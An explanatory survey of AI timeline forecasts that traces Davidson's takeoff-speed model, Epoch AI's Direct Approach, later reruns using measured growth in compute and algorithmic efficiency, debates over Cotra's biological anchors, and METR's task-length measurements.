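The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more increases of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller estimate. A brain 10% larger is associated with roughly 5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add 120 points, and a model ten times larger needs about 100 times as much training compute, or two orders of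 magnitude. But if the hardest tasks require training with long horizons and the easier ones do not, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a referee's report on the draft, objects that several of these figures are lower bounds. People with higher IQs can do harder jobs, but some jobs are also much harder for AI than for people, which widens the gap. The referee would therefore rely on the largest lower bound, whereas Davidson roughly averaged them.

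### One turn of the loop

Davidson modeled two of the three trends behind effective compute, software efficiency and FLOP per dollar, as depending on research. He estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research doubles FLOP per dollar about five times, while each doubling of cumulative spending on software research doubles software efficiency 1.25 times. The third trend, spending, grows faster once AI can automate 6% of tasks, when he assumed investors would "wake up".

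Now suppose AI takes over half the tasks in chip and software research. The researchers can spend all their time on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human work, and AI does at least as much on its half as people did before. Research doubles. Companies can also run far more AI copies than there were researchers, but the tasks that still need people limit how much this helps. Davidson guessed that it could add at most another factor of four. If AI automates a share *x* of the tasks, research speeds up by

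**at least 1 ÷ (1 − x) and at most 1 ÷ (1 − x)³.**

This is 2 to 8 times at one half and 4 to 64 times at three quarters.

A simplified calculation with his numbers shows how one round of automation leads to the next. Once investors recognize AI's potential, people working without AI double software efficiency every 2.2 years, while FLOP per dollar and spending on chips each double about every three years. Together, these trends increase effective compute about 2.2-fold a year, less than the 12-fold annual growth that *Takeoff speeds update* used in a 2025 rerun of the model.

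In the model's code, automating half of all tasks takes 5 × 10³³ FLOP of effective compute, and automating three quarters takes 7 × 10³⁴. If effective compute grows 2.2-fold a year, moving from half to three quarters takes 3.4 years. But if research goes twice as fast once AI does half of it, software efficiency doubles every 1.1 years and FLOP per dollar every 1.5 years. Effective compute then grows 3.8-fold a year, and the same step takes two years. Once AI does three quarters of the research, the research goes at least four times as fast as it would with people alone. Growth in effective compute rises to about 11-fold a year, and the last step, to 10³⁶ FLOP, takes about 13 months.

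The full model also accounts for research getting harder, shortages of equipment and of compute for experiments, and the difficulty of dividing work among many researchers. With Davidson's best guesses, AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about 12 years if it doesn't help with AI research, and in about five if it does.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* quotes Davidson's estimate of how quickly software efficiency would double after AGI. If 20,000 good researchers double it every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumed this would rise a hundredfold, to 4 million, by the time AGI arrived. He also assumed that AGI would have a fairly low training requirement of 10³² FLOP over four months. A tenth of the computers used for training could then run 100 million copies. Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million copies gives about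 two weeks for the next doubling, though Davidson said about a month. The estimate depends on the assumption that 100 million copies can work on the problem at once without getting in each other's way.

### How far the date moved

Sources give different dates for Davidson's model because they refer to different runs.

| Run | Training requirement | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
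| One run with best guesses, in the report | 10³⁶ FLOP | 2050 | 2044 |
| One run with best guesses, online version | 10³⁶ FLOP | – | 2040 |
| Median of 10,000 runs with random inputs | Cotra's distribution, slightly adjusted | 2052 or 2053 | 2043 |
| The same with a lower requirement | median about 10³¹ FLOP | – | late 2033 |

The fairest comparison is between the medians, and Davidson's is about ten years earlier than Cotra's. In the single run from the report, AI's help with research and with economic growth brings the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending by about two. Other changes delay it slightly.

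The 2040 date comes from the online version built by Epoch AI, whose *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains how readers can change the inputs. The difference from 2044 probably comes mostly from an option that lets developers make up for a smaller training run by using more compute to run the finished model. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimated that this trade-off brings AGI forward by about five years.

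AI's help with research therefore changes the date substantially, but the requirement still matters as much as it did in Cotra's model. Lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude also moves the date by about ten years. Davidson's result is not independent support for the 2040 median that Cotra adopted in August 2022, because his work was part of what convinced her to change it, according to Astral Codex Ten's review. The review, written within months of the report, also said that his guess that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034 already looked far too late.

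### Harder tasks that bring AGI closer

Some of the model's results depend on how it spreads difficulty across tasks. A user sets the compute needed for 100% of tasks and the gap between that and the compute needed for 20%, and the code derives the rest of the distribution from those two numbers. If a user raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP but leaves the figure for 20% at 10³², the compute needed for the easiest 5% of tasks falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and rapid growth in AI investment begins about two and a half years sooner. These changes are unjustified, because the user has revised only their view of the hardest tasks.

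A critic rewrote this part of the code so that easy tasks no longer depended on hard ones. The wake-up date did not change, but going from 20% to 100% took 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson defended the original by arguing that tasks close together in difficulty above 20% are probably close together below it too. This is a reasonable default, but it is a guess about the economy that most users would not know they were making.

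The critic also questioned one of Davidson's main lessons. Davidson argued that if AGI's difficulty stays the same, a slower final stretch means an earlier AGI, because AI that helps with research must have arrived sooner. In his model, shortening the stretch by two years delays AGI by three. But the stretch might be slow because AI has trouble replacing people, and then AI would also help less with research. When the critic widened the gap, made the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck and removed the option of longer thinking, the stretch became slower and AGI came later.

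The referee saw errors in the other direction as well. Davidson treats better software as a fixed multiplier on compute, but the advantage of a newer design can grow with scale. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, outperform an older design, the LSTM, by a margin that grows with compute. Extending that measured trend from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP makes transformers about 150 times more efficient than a fixed multiplier would imply. The referee also suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade.

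### Kannegieter's arguments for later dates

Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds (2023)* accepts the feedback loop and gives five reasons why it might turn more slowly.

The model has no input for training data, and Kannegieter expected good data to become scarcer as AI-written text filled the web, publishers withdrew their material and authors sued. Davidson agreed that this could cause delay, but thought that AI-generated data might end up better than random internet text.

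Kannegieter also doubted that more compute would give 2020 methods common sense. The best program had solved 31% of a set of visual puzzles called ARC, while people had solved 84%. Davidson replied that abstract reasoning might come with scale, because understanding cause and effect helps a model predict text it has not seen. He added that full automation might still need new algorithms, for example for memory. Later AI systems have scored far above 31% on ARC, so the puzzles no longer support Kannegieter's argument.

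His third argument is that automation will raise output less than the model assumes. Suppose a trader earns a bank $150,000 a year and costs $100,000 in salary. A program that earns $140,000 and draws no salary is more profitable for the bank, even though its work is worth less. People who lose their jobs may also fail to find equally productive ones. Davidson conceded that his assumptions about growth were "aggressive and unrealistic" but thought the date depended much more on the share of the economy that people invest in AI. Slower growth would matter if it delayed investors' recognition of AI's potential. He had also assumed that displaced workers move to other tasks at once, but he expected this to matter little within AI research, where AI would take over parts of jobs rather than whole ones.

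The fourth argument is about how much extra researchers add when they all work at once. The model raises research effort to the power 0.7, so doubling effort gives 1.6 times the result. Kannegieter cited estimates of this exponent for machine learning between 0.02 and 0.13. At 0.1, doubling effort gives only 1.07 times the result, and the online version's date moves from 2040 to 2045. Daniel Kokotajlo found that the same change added only two or three years with other settings. He also noted that an assistant who makes every researcher twice as fast is different from a second team of researchers. Davidson added that new human researchers tend to be less able than existing ones, while the millionth copy of an AI is as good as the first.

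Last, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could destroy the factories of TSMC, which made about 90% of the most advanced chips. Kannegieter thought competitors would take about 20 months to catch up. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035, so the expected delay would be about eight months. The model leaves out this risk, which affects any forecast based on compute.

### A requirement without the brain

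Davidson still took his training requirement from Cotra, who had based hers on biology. Matthew Barnett, who had criticised the huge range of Cotra's estimate, and his Epoch AI colleague Tamay Besiroglu looked for another source. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), they worked out how much compute a language model needs before an expert can no longer tell its writing from a person's. Epoch AI calls this the Direct Approach. A model that writes long scientific papers that experts cannot distinguish from real ones can presumably do the thinking that such papers require.

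The calculation starts from the part of a model's loss that is avoidable. This excess is exactly the average amount of evidence per token that gives the model away to an ideal judge. For Chinchilla it is 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs about 1.76 units of evidence on average, which takes

1.76 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 7 tokens.

Human judges miss most of this evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu's middle guess is that people need about 53 times as many tokens, or roughly 390 for Chinchilla. They also guessed that a transformative model would have to pass as human for about 21,000 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper. That is 54 times as many tokens as for Chinchilla, so the excess loss has to fall by a factor of 54. Under the scaling law DeepMind's researchers fitted to their models, ten times as much compute reduces the excess by about 30%, so the model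 needs about 11 orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla, or around 10³⁵ FLOP.

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as a soft upper limit, because AI can be competent without resembling people. An excellent Go program, for example, may be easy to tell from a human player.

This method does not require an estimate of the brain's computation, so Yudkowsky's comparison with the brain's 20 watts does not apply to it. It also does not require choosing a horizon length or deciding how much weight to give evolution. Researchers can test parts of it long before TAI by measuring how much text people need to spot a model's writing.

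But the range is hardly narrower than Cotra's. Because loss falls so slowly as compute grows, a tenfold error in either of the two guesses changes the compute requirement by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Together, the guesses give a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude.

The Direct Approach also replaces the assumption about brains with one about scaling laws. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, lists the continuation of current scaling laws among the approach's premises, and here they have to hold across 11 orders of magnitude. The estimate of the unavoidable part of the loss is a particular weakness. DeepMind's researchers fitted a curve to one family of models and one collection of text, and their estimate may not equal the true unpredictability of human writing. A small error hardly matters for Chinchilla, but the approach's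 target loss is only about 0.004 above the unavoidable part, so an error of that size would change the answer completely.

Other objections to Cotra's report also apply to the Direct Approach. Developers would probably find a method that needs less compute than near-perfect imitation, just as Yudkowsky expected them to avoid training a brain-sized network by brute force. Converting the compute requirement into a date still takes forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms, which are the other three parts of Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* replaced some of these forecasts with answers from the 2022 forecasting tournament. The model still implied TAI by 2070, though the tournament's forecasters put the chance of that below 20%.

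### Barnett's own forecast

Because the Direct Approach gives an upper limit, Barnett lowered its result by a few orders of magnitude for his personal estimate. In *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), he centered the compute requirement on 10³² FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. In Davidson's model, a similar requirement leads to world economic growth of more than 30% a year from about 2032. Barnett added roughly four years to that date because robots were still unimpressive, and concluded that TAI would probably arrive within about 15 years if nothing serious got in the way.

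After allowing for regulation, war and mistakes in the model, he put his median 20 to 30 years away, between 2043 and 2053. His requirement was thousands of times lower than Davidson's, but his median was no earlier because Davidson's model includes none of those delays.

Barnett first published a 2% chance of TAI before 2030. A reader pointed out that Davidson's model gave about 28% with a fairly similar requirement, and argued that doubts about a model should raise such a low figure. Barnett raised his estimate to 5% and later to 18%. He said his underlying view had moved only a little, and that the drawing tool he used had made it hard to show a probability that stays very low until 2026 and then rises quickly.

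## 2024 to early 2026: the inputs are measured and the calculation is rerun

Cotra, Davidson and Barnett mostly had to guess how fast training budgets, chips and algorithms would improve. By 2024, researchers at Epoch AI had collected enough data on AI models and chips to estimate these rates, and other people began to rerun the old forecasts with the estimates. In a February 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the estimates with Cotra's forecast and concluded that she had been right about most things but badly wrong about the speed of algorithmic progress.

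### Assumed and measured growth

The table shows the factor by which each input grows in a year. Cotra's columns follow from her budgets and halving times. Most of the measured figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Input | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | 2.2 | 1.3–1.4 | 3.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Length of the largest runs | left out | left out | 1.4 (already part of the cost) |
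| Training compute | 2.9 | 1.7–1.9 | 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2–1.4 | 1.2–1.4 | about 3 |
| Effective compute | 3.5–4.1 | 2.1–2.6 | about 15 |

Cotra expected the largest run to cost $20 million in 2020 and $1 billion in 2025, according to the passages Hadshar quotes from her report. The measured figures cover different periods (FLOP per dollar since 2023, training compute since 2020), so they can be combined only roughly. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth in training compute is fourfold to sixfold. The threefold figure for algorithms is the least certain, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of the newer estimates.

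A longer run also costs more, so the growth in cost already reflects longer runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth in run length at about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate the largest runs will last a full year by around 2029, and Epoch AI thinks much longer ones are unlikely. If runs then stop getting longer, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster.

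Cotra's growth rate for training compute was too low, but her forecast of its level in 2025 was nearly right. She expected the largest run to cost a billion dollars, which at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Her slower growth reached a similar level because she had started too high. Her figure of $20 million for 2020 would have bought 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than GPT-3 took. The agreement is also partly luck, since in 2022 she raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar almost tenfold, and at the new rate a billion dollars would have bought nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025. Either the largest run cost much less than she expected or her correction was too large.

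Her forecast of physical compute differs much more from the trend after 2025, when she expected growth to slow to less than a doubling a year. She thought a company might spend $100 billion on a project's final training run by 2040. She based this on the $50 billion to $100 billion that the relevant companies held in cash, how much they could borrow, and an assumption that a whole project costs two to ten times as much as its final run. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year from $1 billion in 2025, it reaches $100 billion before 2029.

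Companies' total spending on compute has also grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *Our latest work* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. But these totals include the cost of running experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million, while OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024.

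The largest training runs probably can't keep growing this fast for long. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and now grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, their share of new chips doubles every year. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives 2029 as a rough date for a slowdown in compute scaling.

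### Two versions of the comparison

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it actually grew 10.7-fold. John Crox, whose 2025 rerun of Davidson's model supplied many of Alexander's numbers, put the expected growth at 2.5-fold and the actual growth at about 12-fold.

The measured totals differ because they use different growth figures for physical compute. Alexander multiplies 3.6-fold growth in physical compute by threefold algorithmic progress, for a total of 10.8-fold, while Crox starts from four- to fivefold growth in physical compute. Using the fivefold figure from November 2026 with the same threefold algorithmic progress gives a total of 15-fold.

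The expected totals differ because they are for different models. Multiplying Cotra's inputs for the years before 2025 gives 3.5 to 4.1, depending on the anchor, so 3.6 is a fair summary of that period, but it is too high for her model after 2025 and for Davidson's. In the original settings of Davidson's online model, the share of the world economy spent on chips grows 19% a year, the share of chips used for the largest run grows 55% and the economy grows 3%. Combined with slow improvements in software and hardware, these rates give about 2.5. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the measured growth in physical compute, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

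### The study of image classifiers

Cotra spent most of her time on the training requirement and relatively little on the growth rates, as Matthew Barnett pointed out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. For algorithmic progress, she used a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI. They took six open-source programs from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The compute needed fell by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about 1.7 a year.

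Hernandez and Brown found a similar trend in the much older field of optimisation. On fixed hardware, the time commercial software needed to solve a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Cotra also had Paul Christiano's summary of Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields, which implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lengthened the halving times to between two and three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow test such as image classification, but not on reducing the compute needed to train TAI, because nobody has ever trained it. Progress would have to come indirectly, through better language models or classifiers, and might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment and that some readers might prefer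 to adjust the other way.

The adjustment explains only about a third of her error, measured in orders of magnitude. Without it, she would have assumed 1.7-fold progress a year instead of about 1.3-fold, still well short of threefold. Most of the error came from treating image classifiers as a guide to the most advanced AI.

Alexander attributes the difference to the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the large savings, while frontier models still had plenty of room to improve. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* supports part of this explanation. An earlier estimate for language models found that efficiency doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. For training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same kind of calculation gives a doubling about every 13 months, or 1.9-fold growth a year,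 which is close to the rate for image classifiers. Almost all of that gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Hernandez and Brown's result may therefore be accurate for small models but misleading for forecasts of large ones.

One of Alexander's readers asked whether progress at the frontier would also slow once researchers had found the easy efficiency gains there. Alexander wasn't sure. He thought the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability should fall more and more slowly, but that researchers keep moving on to harder tasks, where large gains are still available.

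Cotra had few other estimates to choose from in 2020. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, another forecast, used the same 44-fold figure and 16-month doubling time. By December 2022, Epoch AI had estimated faster progress, with a halving time of nine months (2.5-fold a year). Hadshar cites the nine-month figure.

### What faster growth does to the date

Between the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra thought somebody could afford in 2020 and the 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP of her medium-horizon anchor, there is a gap of about ten orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold growth a year, closing a gap of ten takes

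10 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 = 10 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 18 years.

At 10.7-fold growth it takes

10 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 = 10 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 9.7 years.

Counted from 2020, these waits end in 2038 and around the end of 2029. The first date is well before Cotra's median because growth in her model slows in 2025 and again when spending reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

Alexander suggests that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. But Cotra also capped algorithmic progress, at about a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor. The next table uses the simplified version of her model, keeps her assumptions about spending and chip prices, and gives the year in which somebody could afford the median training compute for that anchor.

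| Algorithmic progress per year | With the thousandfold ceiling | Without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (Cotra) | 2044 | 2042 |
| 1.7-fold (image classifiers) | 2044 | 2038 |
| 3-fold (language models) | 2044 | 2032 |

With the ceiling in place, faster algorithmic progress doesn't bring the date forward. Even at Cotra's slow rate, algorithms reach the ceiling by 2040, but developers don't have enough money and cheap enough chips until 2044.

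Without a ceiling, threefold annual progress brings the date forward by about a decade, so Alexander's suggestion works if the ceilings, which he doesn't discuss, are removed too. But algorithms would then have to be about 700,000 times as efficient in 2032 as in 2020. At threefold a year, they would have reached Cotra's thousandfold limit in the first half of 2026, and the thirtyfold limit she set for the short-horizon anchor in 2023. Either these ceilings were far too low or, as Cotra had feared, much of the measured progress on language models doesn't reduce the compute needed to train TAI.

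### The 2025 rerun of Davidson's model

Davidson's model originally gave 2040 as the year of full automation, when AI could readily do every task people did in the 2020 economy. Crox raised the model's growth rates to match Epoch AI's measurements and lowered its training requirement.

| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | 2040 |
| Measured growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
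| Both | late 2028 |

Davidson's model had no direct setting for algorithmic progress, so Crox had to produce threefold annual growth indirectly. In the model, each doubling of software research doubles efficiency 1.25 times, so he made the inputs to software research grow 2.4-fold a year (2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3). He also made the share of the world's chips used for the largest run grow 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.55-fold.

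Davidson had taken his requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP largely from Cotra's anchors. Epoch AI's later GATE model used the same method, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Crox instead started from what existing AI could do. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

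In Crox's version of Davidson's model, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. If each doubling of the share up to 20% takes the same increase in compute, going from 1% to 2.5% takes about 0.6 orders of magnitude, which leaves 5.4 to reach 100%. Multiplying 10²⁷ by 10^5.4 gives about 2.5 × 10³² FLOP, and Crox used 2 × 10³².

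The 2.5% figure is a judgment, which Crox supported with METR's tests of AI on research engineering and Epoch AI's interviews with AI researchers. The researchers disagreed about how soon AI would automate much of their work but agreed that software engineering would drive the change at first. As a rough check, he reasoned that if AI did 1% of the work of a researcher who earns $500,000 a year, the employer might pay about $500 a month for it, which he thought was probably too low. The compute estimate is also rough. He could calculate it for Meta's Llama 3.1 from the model's published size and amount of training text, but he had to guess the sizes of o1 and Claude from the prices customers paid.

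These guesses have a limited effect on the forecast. The same calculation gives a requirement of 10³³ FLOP if 2024 systems could automate only 1% of research tasks, and about 3 × 10³¹ if they could automate 10%. The difference is 1.5 orders of magnitude, or less than a year and a half of 12-fold annual growth.

The result depends much more on the compute gap between automating 1% and 100% of tasks, which Davidson put at six orders of magnitude on thin evidence. Crox's cautious scenario widens the gap to eight orders of magnitude and assumes that 2024 systems could automate 1% of tasks. This raises the requirement for full automation to 10³⁵ FLOP, only ten times lower than Davidson's original figure. The scenario also assumes much slower growth in compute and algorithms, and it puts full automation around 2035.

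Together, the two changes save less time than the sum of what each saves alone. The lower requirement removes 3.7 orders of magnitude, which would take about nine years to cross at 2.5-fold annual growth but less than three and a half at 12-fold.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. That figure is the average of Crox's three scenarios, all of which also lower the compute requirement. His central scenario gives 2027 or 2028. Updating only the growth rates to the measured values gives late 2034, so about half of the shift from 2040 to 2030 depends on Crox's estimate of how much research AI could already do. With Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, which requires about one-thirtieth of the compute Davidson assumed, correcting the growth rates and removing the ceilings is enough to bring the forecast to the early 2030s.

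Crox also adjusted the growth rates for cost. He expected fivefold growth in compute to become hard to sustain around 2030, when a leading company would need about $600 billion worth of data centres. In his central scenario, growth in compute therefore falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year by the end of the decade. He expected the data centres that train the leading models of 2027 to cost about $10 billion, but later agreed with a reader that this was too low.

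In the central scenario, AI would be able to automate at least 10% of AI research by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. Crox warned that the shape of Davidson's curve probably made the 2025 figure too high and the 2027 figure too low.

### Horizons and the surviving anchors

More accurate estimates of growth rates don't establish which of Cotra's anchors, if any, is right. Alexander argues that METR's measurements rule out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, but have not transformed the world. He also doubts that AI needs a horizon of years, because most projects are shorter than that or people can divide them up, and many employees of AI companies may do valuable work even though they stay for less than a year.

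This treats METR's time horizon, which describes what a finished model can do, as if it were Cotra's effective horizon length, which describes how a model learns. A model trained with feedback on every word can still write a program that would take a person all afternoon.

By Cotra's definition, when models that learned mostly from short tasks complete long ones, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models, because developers also train them on whole problems and reward them only for the final answer, which is a longer horizon. Calculating the effect on the average horizon would require knowing how much compute went into each kind of training.

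A model trained with far more than 10³¹ FLOP of effective compute that was not transformative would be evidence against the short-horizon anchor. This has not happened in any run with a published compute estimate. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year after 2020, they were about 240 times as efficient by then, and the run was equivalent to roughly 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

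The table starts from that figure in mid-2025 and shows when a run would reach each anchor's median, ignoring Cotra's ceilings. In the last column, physical compute stops growing at the start of 2030, but algorithms keep improving threefold a year.

| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Reached at 15-fold growth | Reached if physical compute stops growing in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | already passed | already passed |
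| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2027 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2029 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2030 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2033 | 2038 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2036 | 2044 |

Only the lifetime anchor has clearly become less plausible. Grok 4's training run used about twelve times the anchor's median compute, and the model did not transform the economy. But that multiple depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. At the rate Cotra assumed for this anchor, the run counts as only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is below the median. The anchor's distribution also spans several orders of magnitude, so passing the median removes about half of its probability.

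No anchor has been confirmed either, since TAI would have to arrive first. If it arrives around 2030, that would be weak evidence for any exact compute requirement, even though the medium-horizon anchor would look accurate. At 15-fold growth a year, effective compute grows by three and a half orders of magnitude in the three years from 2027, so a wide range of requirements would give a date near 2030. TAI could also arrive then for reasons unrelated to horizons or brains.

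Alexander thinks the choice between horizons matters little compared with the growth rate, which is roughly true while growth is fast. The short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes six years to cross at 15-fold annual growth and nearly 15 years at threefold. If physical compute levels off around 2030, the most important factor in the calculation could be whether developers have reached the requirement by then.

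### The argument over the report's merit

Alexander's retrospective restarted the 2021 argument about whether Cotra should have attempted the calculation. He thinks most of her premises held up. More compute continued to improve AI, spending grew about as she expected until 2025, and researchers could describe better algorithms as a multiplier on compute. He also notes that no new method has replaced deep learning, though Yudkowsky had thought one might. Yudkowsky had argued that TAI would come before 2050, either because deep learning worked sooner than Cotra thought or because somebody found something better. Alexander gives him credit for this reasoning and thinks the first is happening.

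A critic replied on LessWrong that Alexander had overlooked a change of method. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Progress still sped up, because developers had taught models to reason at length before answering. The critic considered this the kind of invention that Yudkowsky said would upset the calculation. Alexander had already mentioned the change, but thought it too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude.

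GPT-5 is a selective example, since Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. One commenter also argued that longer reasoning had provided about two years of progress at little cost but could not keep doing so, because it soon costs more than hiring a person. Still, the critic has found a weakness in Alexander's defence, because if every useful invention counts as algorithmic progress, no invention can show that the framework was wrong. The framework can be tested only if somebody states the rate of algorithmic progress in advance, and Cotra's stated rate was far too low.

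The critic's main objection was that a rough estimate works only when the person making it roughly understands each quantity. If somebody multiplies five quantities and each guess is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of about 4.7, which is why such estimates often work surprisingly well. But Cotra's horizon alone ranged from one second to 32 years, a factor of a billion.

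The evolution anchor counts the computation nematodes did, which the critic said has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build an intelligent machine. The critic took this as a warning that the method was probably unreliable elsewhere too. Alexander had answered that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The critic compared this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth after averaging in the return of Christ at one end and the arrival of helpful aliens at the other. Removing both would leave the forecast unchanged, but nobody would trust the rest of the economist's work on it.

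The comparison is unfair to the neural-network anchors, which used measured relationships between model size, data and performance. It works better as a criticism of averaging the anchors. Averaging reduces error when the estimates are independent measurements of one quantity, but Cotra's anchors are competing theories, of which at most one or two can be right, and they all use the same estimate of the brain's computation.

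Another reader suspected that Cotra had unintentionally steered toward a date that seemed respectable at Open Philanthropy, and that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the result reasonable. Alexander doubted it, because she had used practically the only study available and had openly explained how she adjusted it. The reader replied that her 2022 revision included several other changes that brought the date forward, some of which she could have made in 2020. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this.

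Yudkowsky was harsher about Open Philanthropy than about Cotra. In comments on LessWrong, he wrote that his 2021 essay had been "clearly correct in retrospect" and had changed almost nothing at the foundation. He probably would not have objected if the foundation had called the report obviously wrong but something others might build on one day. Others replied that many people in 2020 expected TAI even later, so the report had moved them in the right direction. They added that Cotra had revised her median by ten years within two years. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late by the standards of 2026, but he had given no date of his own to compare with hers.

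Kokotajlo defended Cotra's report, having put his own values into its spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked what use the framework was if it could produce 2030 as easily as 2050, and suspected that people chose the date first and then looked for inputs to match. Kokotajlo agreed that people often do this, but said that working with the model had changed his own mind. The framework has also produced 2036 with Hobbhahn's inputs and about 2090 with the superforecasters'. Measured growth is now strong evidence against the inputs behind 2090, which had the cost of the largest run doubling only every 8.4 years. It can't settle the disagreement between Cotra and Kokotajlo, which was mainly about the training requirement, because nobody has measured that.

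## 2025: task-length trends, the AI 2027 scenario and a swing to later dates

In 2025 many forecasters shifted from estimating the training requirement to using a trend in what AI could already do. In March, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A month later, the forecasters behind *AI 2027* extended that trend to argue that AI might take over coding at a leading company within two years. By December, they and several others had moved their dates later, although the trend had not slowed.

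### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. Sixty-six take a programmer 30 seconds or less; one of these is to pick the file most likely to contain a password. Almost all the others take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trades run up to 30 times as fast.

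People with about five years of relevant experience made more than 800 attempts at these tasks. METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of each task, and estimated the length itself for 21 tasks. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and software marked the results. To find an AI's horizon, METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)**

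An AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task as long as its horizon. The number β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and METR fitted it separately for each AI. METR found that the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time is typically four to six times shorter than its horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If its 80% length is five times shorter, or 22 minutes, β is about 0.86. The curve then gives o3 a 95% chance on a four-minute task and a 22% chance on an eight-hour one.

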